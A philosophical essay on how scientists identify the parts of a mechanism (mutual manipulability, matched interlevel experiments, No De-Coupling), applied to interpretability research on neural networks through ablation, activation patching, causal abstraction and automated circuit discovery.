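The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to define betweenness in terms of probability. Roughly, B is between A and C if C is more probable given B than given A and, once we know B happened, learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of C. Wesley Salmon objected that an event can be between two others even though it makes the outcome less likely. For example, a football can go into the goal off the referee's head, although a shot that hits the referee usually misses. Craver and colleagues conclude that betweenness requires a continuous productive process, in which A helps to produce B and B helps to produce C. They leave open exactly what production is.

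Betweenness is distinct from the experiments that detect it, so something can be a part without passing MIE. Researchers may have other evidence of betweenness, such as the order of events or the anatomical connections between components. Craver and colleagues also describe two kinds of part that the test tends to miss.

The first is a redundant part. Either kidney can regulate plasma osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, without the other. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and the concentration stays much the same. The removed kidney therefore fails CR1i, even though both kidneys were regulating the concentration before the surgery.

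The second is a part that doesn't change. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Pedalling turns the spindle, and someone could drive the bicycle by turning the spindle directly. Removing the bracket would stop the bicycle, so it passes CR1i, but pedalling doesn't alter the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. Craver and colleagues still count it as part of the drive train. They think every mechanism depends on standing conditions of this kind. For instance, the worm's touch neuron has to exist before the tap can make it fire.

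### Is this still an account of parts?

Baumgartner and Casini object that MIE turns constitution into a kind of causation. Mutual manipulability was supposed to describe a two-way dependence between a whole and its parts. In MIE, the part depends on the input and the output depends on the part, but the whole is no longer one of the variables. If the phenomenon is the relation between taps and movements, tapping the worm doesn't change it. An experimenter would have to change how the worm responds to taps, perhaps by rewiring its nervous system. Finding the parts therefore becomes the familiar problem of finding the causal structure between two variables.

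This may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know where a mechanism ends, since an explanation made of causes can still have a boundary. Their second and more damaging objection is that MIE can confirm that something is a part but can never show that something isn't. A failed test leaves the matter open, because the candidate could be like the kidney or the bracket. Craver had used mutual manipulability to rule out increased blood flow as a component of the mechanism for a mental task, and MIE can't be used for that. It also can't establish whether an explanation includes all and only the relevant parts, which was Craver's standard for a good one.

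Baumgartner and Casini say this matters in the debate over whether human thinking can include things outside the body. One philosopher has used MIE to argue that a wearable holographic display is part of the process by which its user predicts a protein's structure. The test could support that conclusion, but no result could support the opposite one, so it can't settle the dispute fairly.

They also argue that "causally between" could mean three things. On the path reading, it means a causal path runs from ψin through φ to ψout. MIE is enough to establish this, but it is stronger than necessary. CR2\* shows that the input affects φ, and either of the other two experiments shows that φ affects the output. Matching is then unnecessary, because a path exists as long as some value of φ depends on the input and some value of φ, possibly a different one, affects the output.

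On the process reading, a change at the start of a causal path must be able to affect what happens at the end. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the difference with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Suppose hair grows when testosterone falls below a certain level, but the drug can't lower it that far. The drug then affects testosterone, and testosterone affects hair growth, but taking the drug never makes hair grow. Matching looks designed to exclude cases like this. The process reading also fits what Craver and colleagues say about production, but it means that passing MIE isn't enough.

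### A part that passes every test but transmits nothing

To show this, Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with two routes from input to output, one through φ and one through another component, ω. Each of these variables is either on or off. A further variable, δ, stands for the background conditions and can take three values, δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. With ↔ for "exactly when", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", three equations govern the system:

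1. ω ↔ ψin
2. φ ↔ δ₁ ∨ (δ₃ ∧ ψin)
3. ψout ↔ (δ₁ ∧ ω ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₂ ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₃ ∧ ω)

So ω always copies the input, while how φ and the output behave depends on the context. Suppose an experimenter happens to run each of the three experiments in a different context.

| Context | When is φ on? | When is the output on? | Experiment and result | Where the route through φ is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Always | When φ and ω are both on | CR1i: with the input on, switching φ off switches the output off | The input doesn't affect φ |
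| δ₂ | Only if someone switches it on | When φ is on | CR1e: switching φ on switches the output on | The input doesn't affect φ |
| δ₃ | When the input is on | When ω is on | CR2\*: switching the input on switches on both φ and the output | φ doesn't affect the output |

Every experiment succeeds, and matching holds because φ takes the same values throughout. MIE therefore counts φ as a part, but the input does not affect the output through φ in any context. In δ₁ and δ₂ the input does not affect φ, and in δ₃ it affects φ but the effect goes no further.

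Baumgartner and Casini note that Woodward's theory already includes a test that gives the right answer. The experimenter keeps the background fixed, holds ω at its original value, changes the input and checks whether the output changes. The output doesn't change in any of the three contexts, so φ transmits nothing. If the experimenter holds φ off instead, the input can still change the output through ω in δ₃. Only ω is therefore a part on the process reading.

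The counterexample depends on doing the experiments in different contexts. If MIE required the same context throughout, and required the experimenter to check that φ is off when the input is off, φ would fail. In δ₁, φ is on whether or not the input is on. In δ₂, the input produces no output, so CR2\* can't succeed, and in δ₃, switching φ off leaves the output on. This modest-looking repair could be hard to carry out in biology. *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, by Şerban and Holm, discusses research on long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons that many neuroscientists associate with memory. Researchers first recorded LTP in the brains of live rabbits. They later turned to slices of hippocampus, which allow finer measurements but require cutting many of the existing connections, so a neuron may play a different role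 in a slice than in the animal.

### Where standing conditions lead

Neither the path reading nor the process reading counts the bottom bracket as a part, because pedalling has no effect on it. That suggests a third reading, the modulation reading, on which a part either lies on the route from input to output or modulates what happens along it. Baumgartner and Casini, who named this reading, compare the bracket to the oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match starts a fire only if oxygen is present, but the match doesn't produce the oxygen, so the oxygen isn't causally between the match and the fire.

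Craver and colleagues argue that the bicycle's bracket is between pedalling and moving because it takes part in an event between them, the turning of the spindle. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this shows only that the bracket is between them in space and time, not that it is causally between them. The weight of the frame and the friction of the tyres are also involved in such events.

If standing conditions also counted as parts, then gravity, a moderate temperature and the friction of the road would be parts of the mechanism that moves the bicycle, and nearly every mechanism would include much of its surroundings. The obvious way to keep the bracket and leave out gravity is to require that parts belong to the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues can't do this because they dropped the requirement that X be part of a system S. They count dropping it as an advantage of MIE, because a phenomenon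 no longer needs a system that performs it.

This seems to me the most serious problem for MIE as an account of boundaries. MIE is meant to include some things that the process doesn't change, but it has no principle for deciding which. Calling the bracket a background condition, as Craver originally did with the heart in word-stem completion, would remove the difficulty, but it would also mean accepting that a mechanism can depend completely on something outside it.

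### No De-Coupling

Craver's test fails because whatever causes a change in a phenomenon also changes at least one of its constituents by a separate path. Baumgartner and Casini call this coupling, and their own theory, No De-Coupling (NDC), starts from it. They hold that constitution differs from other relations because this coupling cannot be broken.

Many things are coupled for a while without one being part of the other. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* gives the example of someone hitting a moving car with a huge hammer, which stops the car and breaks the windscreen. The blow is a common cause of both. But the driver can also stop the car by braking, which leaves the windscreen intact. If the windscreen constituted the car's motion, the two could not be separated in this way.

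The full definition concerns a phenomenon Ψ and a set of variables V, which contains Ψ and whatever else the scientist is analysing. Φ₁ is constitutively relevant to Ψ if and only if there is some such V, with a subset **Φ** = {Φ₁, …, Φₙ}, that satisfies four conditions:

- **Parthood:** whenever the activities in **Φ** occur together, they are a spatiotemporal part of an occurrence of Ψ.
- **Coupling:** any variable in V that causes Ψ also causes some member of **Φ**, along a separate path.
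- **Minimality:** no member can be removed from **Φ** without breaking Coupling.
- **No De-Coupling:** Coupling continues to hold however many further variables the scientist adds to V.

Coupling concerns the causes a scientist has considered so far, and No De-Coupling extends it to all the others. Minimality excludes unnecessary members from the set. Without it, one could add the windscreen to a set containing the engine, brakes and wheels, and every cause of the car's motion would still affect something in the set. Krickel raises this problem for Baumgartner and Gebharter's earlier criterion, which applied to a set as a whole and seemed unable to pick out its individual members.

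The inference to constitution is an inference to the best explanation. As with Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion, the evidence is a series of failed attempts to change the phenomenon alone, and it is stronger when the attempts are more varied.

One successful attempt to break a proposed set's coupling would show that the set is wrong, but not that any particular member is irrelevant, because that member might belong to another set whose coupling can't be broken. Baumgartner and Casini therefore accept that claims about what is not a part are also provisional. They maintain that NDC still draws a line between parts and non-parts, even if scientists can never be certain where it is.

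### Objections to No De-Coupling

Krickel thinks this uncertainty is a serious defect. A scientist needs only one suitable intervention to show that one thing causes another, but to show that one thing constitutes another on an account like NDC, the scientist has to show that a certain kind of intervention doesn't exist, and no finite number of experiments can do that. Since a purely causal model always fits the data equally well, Krickel asks whether anyone has enough reason to look for a further relation, and doubts that scientists reason this way.

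There is some evidence about how scientists do reason. Şerban and Holm argue that NDC describes research on memory better than mutual manipulability does. In their view, experiments on LTP and memory are better understood as attempts to separate the two than as direct tests of constitution, and the repeated failure of these attempts supports the claim that LTP is part of the mechanism. Aizawa and Headley (2022), in *Abduction and composition*, also find abductive reasoning in neuroscience, in the work that explained a neuron's electrical signals by the movement of ions. They propose that scientists turn to abduction when they can intervene on a cell but can't detect what happens inside it, and so can't run the paired experiments Craver described. This answers part of Krickel's doubt, because it suggests that scientists do infer composition from its explanatory power. It is weaker support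 for NDC itself, which requires that scientists reason from failed attempts at separation.

Krickel also objects to representing a phenomenon by a single variable. When a neuron fires, its voltage rises, peaks and falls, and then the neuron briefly can't fire again. Different ion channels matter at different stages. If Ψ stands for the whole sequence, we can learn that a channel is relevant to Ψ without learning which stage it helps to explain.

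Background conditions are a further difficulty. Baumgartner and Casini say that NDC excludes the bottom bracket because the bracket and the bicycle's movement are independent and so have no common causes. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the bracket as influencing the movement. Rust that jams the bracket also slows the bicycle, so the rust is a common cause of changes in both. Minimality is a better reason to exclude the bracket. The rust also slows the spindle, so a set that contains the spindle doesn't need the bracket.

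But the same reasoning may exclude too much. Suppose that Ψ covers only whether the worm backs away, and that every way of changing this also changes what its muscles do. The muscles alone would then satisfy Coupling. Any adequate set would have to include them, since an experimenter could stimulate them directly, and Minimality would then remove the touch neuron. One way to keep the neuron is to define Ψ as the whole response to touch, which can vary even when the muscles' activity doesn't. Which parts count under NDC may therefore depend on how finely the scientist describes the phenomenon.

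### Krickel's and Kistler's alternatives

Krickel's own proposal, from 2018, is to save mutual manipulability by dividing the phenomenon into stages. When a mouse swims through a pool of cloudy liquid in search of a hidden platform, its hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, is active for part of the swim. That activity can't cause the whole swim or be caused by it, because it is part of the swim. But where the mouse enters the pool can affect its later hippocampal activity, which can affect when it reaches the platform. On Krickel's account, something is constitutively relevant if and only if it is a spatial part of the phenomenon, an earlier stage of the phenomenon causes it, and it causes a later stage. This resembles MIE, but it still requires parthood and can exclude things. The mouse's stomach is normally irrelevant because its activity neither depends on the swim nor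 affects it. Krickel allows that if one mouse's stomach growled when the mouse moved quickly, and this disturbed its movements, the stomach would be part of the mechanism in that mouse, though not in mice generally.

Kistler argues that causal betweenness leaves no room for levels. The worm's touch neuron is itself a mechanism, made up of ion channels and other molecules. If being a part just means being a link between input and output, we can replace the neuron with the chain of molecular events inside it, then replace each of those with something smaller, until we are left with one long chain of fundamental events and "neuron" is only a label for a stretch of it. Kistler calls this mechanistic nihilism and rejects it, because scientists manipulate and measure whole worms and neurons as well as their smallest parts. In his alternative, researchers first use techniques suited to each level,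 such as touching the worm's head or putting an electrode into a neuron, to work out the causes and effects of each candidate part. They then combine these partial models, using facts about location and timing to decide what is part of what. They infer constitution when they build the combined model, and no single experiment reveals it. Kistler describes this as a sketch, but his criticism of betweenness matters for the choice of units, because if levels were only labels, nothing in the worm would make neurons better units than molecules.

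### How the accounts compare

| | Mutual manipulability (MM) | Matched interlevel experiments (MIE) | No De-Coupling (NDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it identify parts? | Not as Craver stated it. With Woodward's amendment parts can pass, but so can things linked only by a common cause | Yes on the path reading. On the process reading, only if the experiments share a context and include controls | Provisionally, after repeated failures to break the coupling |
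| Does it exclude non-parts? | Only if every part must pass both conditions | No | Provisionally |
| Does it yield a unique boundary? | Only if every part must pass both conditions, and the original version then excludes everything | No, only a list of confirmed parts | In principle, once the phenomenon and the candidate variables are fixed |
| Is each kidney a part? | Yes, if the experimenter cancels out compensation by the other | Yes according to its authors, but the test can miss it | Yes |
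| Is the bottom bracket a part? | No if every part must pass both conditions, otherwise open | Yes according to its authors, but the test misses it | No according to its authors |

Everyone agrees that the bicycle needs the bracket and that pedalling doesn't change it. The accounts differ over whether a mechanism includes whatever it needs or only what takes part in the change. For standing conditions, at least, the boundary therefore depends partly on which of these we mean by "part".

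NDC comes closest to giving a unique boundary, but even it allows several adequate sets of parts. Baumgartner and Casini say that both kidneys are constituents although they may not belong to the same minimal set. Anything that belongs to at least one adequate set is a part, so two scientists could find different sets without either being mistaken. A list of parts taken from only one of those sets would be incomplete.

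However, that uniqueness is limited, because a set of neurons and a set of ion channels might each satisfy the definition, so NDC doesn't determine which units a scientist should use. It also requires the phenomenon to be specified in advance. Like MM and MIE, it sets no minimum size for a change, so a part with a barely measurable effect can qualify just as well as one the phenomenon could not occur without.

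## Do these tests carry over to a neural network?

Craver's experiments on worms and brains have close counterparts in interpretability research. For example, a name mover head in the IOI circuit attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output. The input condition is the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink. The output condition is the model's preference for "Mary", and the head's activity is copying the name that occurs only once. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

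| Experiment on the worm | Counterpart for the head | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the neuron, then tap the worm (CR1i) | Run the clean prompt and ablate the head, for instance by noising it | The preference for "Mary" weakens |
| Stimulate the neuron without a tap (CR1e) | Run the corrupted prompt and denoise the head, or steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations | The answer shifts towards "Mary" |
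| Tap the worm and record from the neuron (CR2*) | Run the clean prompt and record where the head attends and what it writes | The head copies "Mary", which it doesn't do on the corrupted prompt |

In the last row, the researcher changes the prompt, which comes before anything the head does. The table therefore follows matched interlevel experiments (MIE) rather than Craver's original test, so the incoherence argument doesn't apply to it.

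### What is easier than in biology, and what is not

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine neuroscientists who could record and change any neural activity with unlimited precision. Researchers who study artificial networks are often in that position already. They can read any value in the model and set it to any number, limited mainly by the cost of computing.

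This makes Woodward's conditions easy to meet. Overwriting a head's output overrides everything that would have determined it, and the new value can reach the logits only along the head's outgoing edges. Researchers can also run all three experiments on the same pair of prompts in the same model. This avoids Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample to MIE, in which a component passed each test in a different context while transmitting nothing. It is also simple in a network to run the check they recommended, holding the other route fixed while varying the input.

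A model's forward pass is normally repeatable too, but the analysis built on it may not be. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) reran one of their experiments with the same code and random seed on a different graphics processor, and some detection scores changed by as much as 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the numerical procedures used to choose which directions to intervene on.

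A network can compensate for damage even when experimenters have perfect access to it, as the backup name movers in IOI show. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups make up about 70% of the loss, which would leave only about 30% of the ablated head's contribution visible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* compares this with research on zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Craver assumed that experimenters could cancel out such compensation, and in a network they can if they know which later heads to freeze at their pre-ablation values.

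A component can also have a real effect while its role remains unclear. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical when researchers patch whole components. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching can distinguish them.

### Two components and a gate

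When a component C depends on two others, A and B, noising and denoising can pick out different parts, and MIE's first two conditions then give different results too. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and C drives the output.

| | C on the clean and corrupted prompts | Noise A alone (CR1i) | Denoise A alone (CR1e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 and 0 | C falls to 0, so A passes | C stays at 0, so A fails |
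| C = A OR B | 1 and 0 | C stays at 1, so A fails | C rises to 1, so A passes |

The same holds for B. An analyst who kept only components that pass both tests would report C alone as the circuit, although A and B carry the signal in both cases. Under MIE, a failed test leaves the matter open, so MIE neither rules out A and B as parts nor confirms them. Both do satisfy the weaker rule that Baumgartner and Casini derived for the path reading, since each affects the output in one of the two experiments.

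Stimulation alone can be misleading, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" onto the next word, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace" to raise the logit of "Prize". If the researcher starts from random words and restores only the neuron's output, the model outputs "Prize" again. Restoring only the head's output does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron is sufficient only because its restored value already contains the results of the earlier steps. Denoising generally finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of places through which the whole signal passes. Noising can also reveal the steps before that cross-section.

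### Activations the model never produces

MIE's matching condition requires the activity an experimenter produces to resemble the activity that normally occurs. Ablation can easily violate this. If a head's output along some direction is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, replacing it with its average sets it to 0, a value the head never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the concern that both zeros and averages take a model too far from activations it could have, and prefers to copy in values from another input.

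Copied values can still form unnatural combinations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations, plotted on two axes, fill a disc of radius r, and we combine the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point. Each coordinate occurs naturally, but the new point lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. If the natural activations fill a convex shape, such swaps always stay inside it only if the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

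Grant and colleagues then looked for the problem in real language models, using three kinds of intervention:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation;
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features;
- swapping values along directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a map to locate a chosen variable within a layer.

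Grant and colleagues compared the resulting activations with natural ones, using samples of up to 2,000 vectors, and measured how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. All three interventions moved activations further from the natural distribution than their baseline. They point out that this doesn't show that the conclusions drawn from such interventions are wrong, because later layers may ignore the change.

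A small network of theirs shows how it can matter. It takes in four numbers and has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its total input is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. The third unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two. For the natural examples of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), this unit outputs exactly 0 and the other units make the decision. Now take (0, 0, 1, 0), an example of class B, and add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit outputs

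0.5 + 0.5 − 1 − (−0.5) = 0.5

and the other two output nothing. The network switches to class A, as the experimenter predicted, but only because of a unit that no natural example activates. If the experimenter moves the activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A examples, the switch no longer occurs. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway.

Nobody knows in advance which successful interventions on a real model work through hidden pathways, so Liu and Chen added their own to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They designed these pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt, then ran 1,405,500 interventions. The tasks included choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. By switching off the added pathways, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

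Rejecting interventions that push an activation far from its natural values worked badly as a safeguard. Liu and Chen scored each measure of distance by how often it placed a wrong-mechanism success farther from natural activations than a genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two measures that compare an activation with its natural neighbours scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task. The misleading interventions thus tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small change in the activation change the decision.

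A better test, by Liu and Chen, restricted later neurons to the ranges they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also accounted for combinations did better in most cases.

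These results count against matching as Craver and colleagues state it. Matching compares a part's activity in different experiments, but a part can stay within its normal range while the rest of the network responds in a way it never normally does. A stronger condition would also cover downstream components, including their combined activity, but it would be much harder to check.

The evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring, at least for simple interventions. Copying a whole activation from one run into another never produced a success that depended mainly on neurons outside their natural ranges. For ordinary DAS and for adding average differences, at most 0.8% of successes did. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the check for out-of-range neurons flagged about 30% of this version's successes on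 verb agreement under some settings. However, the check caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its natural range but the combination was unnatural, so it could have missed similar pathways in unmodified models. Neither study tested zero or mean ablation, which many circuit studies use.

### Standing conditions in a network

Networks contain standing conditions like the bicycle's bottom bracket, and whether they fall inside the circuit depends on the ablation method. Suppose a neuron receives a signal a from component A and a signal b from component B, and outputs

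max(0, a + b − 2).

A sends 3 on IOI prompts and 0 on the reference prompts used for ablation. B sends 2 on all of them. The neuron therefore outputs 3 on IOI prompts and 0 on reference prompts.

| Ablation method | Output on IOI prompts without A | Output on IOI prompts without B | Components that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or resample | 0 | 3 | A |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | A and B |

Mean ablation replaces B's signal with its average, which is also 2, so nothing changes and B is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation sets the signal to 0, which removes two thirds of the output. The position edge in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer behaves this way.

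Most real components probably combine a constant part with a varying one. If B sends 2.5 on IOI prompts and 2 on the others, the neuron's normal output is 3.5. Mean ablation of B reduces that output by 0.5, the extra amount B sends on IOI prompts. Zero ablation reduces it by 2.5 because it also removes the 2 that B sends on every prompt.

Whether a component of a network counts as a standing condition depends on which prompts the researcher compares. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses any that determine that the answer should be a country, because those behave the same on both prompts. If the researcher instead compared the first prompt with one on an unrelated subject, the missed components might vary and be included in the circuit.

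This is a problem for MIE because B always sends 2. An experimenter can change the result through B only by giving it a value it never has, and the matching condition forbids that. Craver and colleagues accept that their test may miss standing conditions, but it must miss any component that is strictly constant across the chosen prompts.

There is good reason, then, to prefer mean or resample ablation for tracing what carries the difference between "Mary" and "John". Zero ablation is more relevant for finding out what the model needs in order to answer at all, as when an engineer is deciding which components to delete. But it shows only that the model depends on B's signal being present, and the size of the effect comes from a state the intact model never enters. The two methods correspond to the two meanings of "part" in the dispute over the bottom bracket, so readers can't tell which meaning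 a report of a circuit uses unless it names the ablation method.

### Causal abstraction

So far each intervention has targeted a component such as a head or neuron. Researchers often want to intervene on something more abstract, such as "the name that occurs twice", which may be spread over many neurons and take many forms. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when they can do this. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

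It compares two causal models, each consisting of variables and functions that determine their values. The low-level model L might be a network, and the high-level model H an algorithm that the network may be running. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

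τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought. Given two pairs of objects, the subject has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 if the left pair matches, and B₂, which is 1 if the right pair matches, and then outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that does this. If x₁ and x₂ are the left pair, coded as 0 or 1, two of its hidden units compute

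h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Units h₁ and h₂ are both 0 when the left pair matches, and either (1, 0) or (0, 1) when it differs. Those last two states have the same effect on the rest of the network, so either one realises "the left pair differs". To set B₁ to 0, the experimenter sets h₁ and h₂ to either state.

In practice, researchers take the realiser from another run. Suppose the network receives (0, 0, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and the experimenter copies in the values of h₁ and h₂ from a run on (0, 1, 0, 0). The algorithm predicts that the network's answer will change from 1 to 0, and it does. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

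An algorithm's variables can be harder to locate in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, earlier work could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons. Rotating the space of a layer's activations, which describes the same activity along different axes, made the match possible. DAS finds this rotation by training it.

### Does this avoid the incoherence argument?

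Baumgartner and Gebharter objected to intervening on a whole with respect to its own parts. Causal abstraction never requires this, because B₁ belongs to the algorithm, its realisers h₁ and h₂ belong to the network, and no causal arrow connects the two models. Setting B₁ is an ordinary intervention with respect to the algorithm's output, as is setting h₁ and h₂ with respect to the network's output. Under the maps, these count as the same change described in two ways.

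The theory therefore allows fat-handed interventions by design. Setting B₁ also sets its realisers, just as making a mimosa fold its leaves changes the plant's cells. Woodward's amended conditions permit this because they exempt whatever a variable supervenes on.

The drawback that Baumgartner and Gebharter found in the amendment also applies here, since interventions alone don't reveal what is part of what. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation guarantees that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but doesn't specify where in the network each high-level variable is. Specifying that requires a constructive abstraction, which divides the low-level variables into a separate group for each high-level variable, plus a group for the rest. The analyst, or a training procedure such as DAS, proposes this division, and experiments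 then test it.

The leftover group can include parts of the mechanism. In the network that Geiger and colleagues built, a second hidden layer combines the results for the two pairs and passes them to the output. None of its units corresponds to a variable in the algorithm, so the whole layer is left over. Yet ablating it would prevent the network from doing the task, and it lies causally between input and output, so it would count as a part under MIE. Causal abstraction establishes which units realise the steps of a chosen algorithm, but finding the boundary of a circuit requires another test.

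### When every algorithm fits

The rotation in DAS is one of many ways to redescribe a layer. Geiger and colleagues give an example of what happens when more are allowed. A system computes the final answer to the matching task in one step from all four inputs. It separately checks whether the left pair matches, but doesn't use the result. With a suitable redescription, the system counts as implementing the stepwise algorithm. Setting B₁ then involves fixing one variable and changing which inputs another depends on. Ordinary ablation would exclude the component that checks the left pair, because removing it leaves the answer unchanged.

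Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If researchers may use any invertible map on each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
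4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can use the activation to compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. The third means that the map can always select an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore perform the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

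Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models on IOI with an algorithm that picks the answer based on which of two orders the names come in. Using flexible maps built from reversible neural networks, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy throughout training. Linear maps came close to that only once the model was fully trained.

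That contrast suggests allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the model encodes the relevant information linearly, but they can't justify it as a general rule. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in a non-linear form, which linear maps would miss. Geiger and colleagues reply that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Researchers could instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on how to make the same trade-off for probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations.

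Generalisation is a more promising restriction because it is testable. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues argue that such failures matter. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any map, since even a contrived one gives a researcher control over the network. But they think this claim explains little unless the map also helps predict what the network will do with new inputs, and they expect that only when the map follows how the network itself works. Requiring generalisation excludes maps that memorise their training data, but it may still leave several that generalise about equally well. How far a map must generalise also depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

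Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to circuits like the one for IOI. Those circuits consist of attention heads that the model's designers specified, so the analyst doesn't train a map to identify them. Ablating a head in an untrained model can't make the model able to solve IOI. Researchers who use heads avoid the trivial matches by fixing their units in advance, but any arbitrariness in that choice carries over to the circuit.

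## How far does the analyst's threshold fix a circuit's edge?

Mutual manipulability, MIE and No De-Coupling set no minimum size for an effect. This rarely matters in biology, because instruments can't detect very small effects, but researchers who study neural networks can detect a change in the fifth decimal place of a logit.

Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so ablating almost any edge will shift the logits a little on some prompt. Taken literally, tests that count any such shift would put nearly the whole network into the mechanism for nearly every behaviour. Gomes (2025) encountered a practical version of this problem in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, a study of how a language model processes phrases like "a piece of cake". If the replacement text is different enough from the original, such as an unrelated non-English word, patching almost any edge will probably have an effect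 above the threshold.

Researchers need a cut-off, which the philosophical accounts don't supply, even if they only want to explain why GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" and not the exact logit difference. An edge that moves the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.55 doesn't change the ranking, so testing whether each edge changes the ranking would exclude it without a threshold. But the same test would exclude four hundred edges that each contribute 0.01, even though together they could account for the whole preference. And on a prompt where the two names are nearly tied, an effect of 0.01 can decide the answer.

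### Where the algorithms get their cut-off

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by hand. Algorithms can now do much of this work, but each has a number that the analyst must set.

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the main algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with the full graph G and prunes it, working back from the output to the input. At each edge it does the following:

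1. Take the current graph H and replace the value on this edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. Call the result H′.
2. Measure how far the predictions of H and H′ are from those of G. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
3. Delete the edge permanently if D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ, and otherwise keep it.

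The analyst sets τ, which limits the divergence each deletion can add but not the total. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. With 30,000 deletions at τ = 0.01, the rule would allow a total divergence of up to 300, so the analyst still has to test the finished circuit. The order of deletions also matters, because ACDC tests each edge in a graph that earlier deletions have changed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports substantially different circuits at the same τ when only the order of heads within a layer varied.

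The threshold can even determine whether a circuit includes a whole type of component. ACDC recovered IOI's negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, only when the threshold τ was very small.

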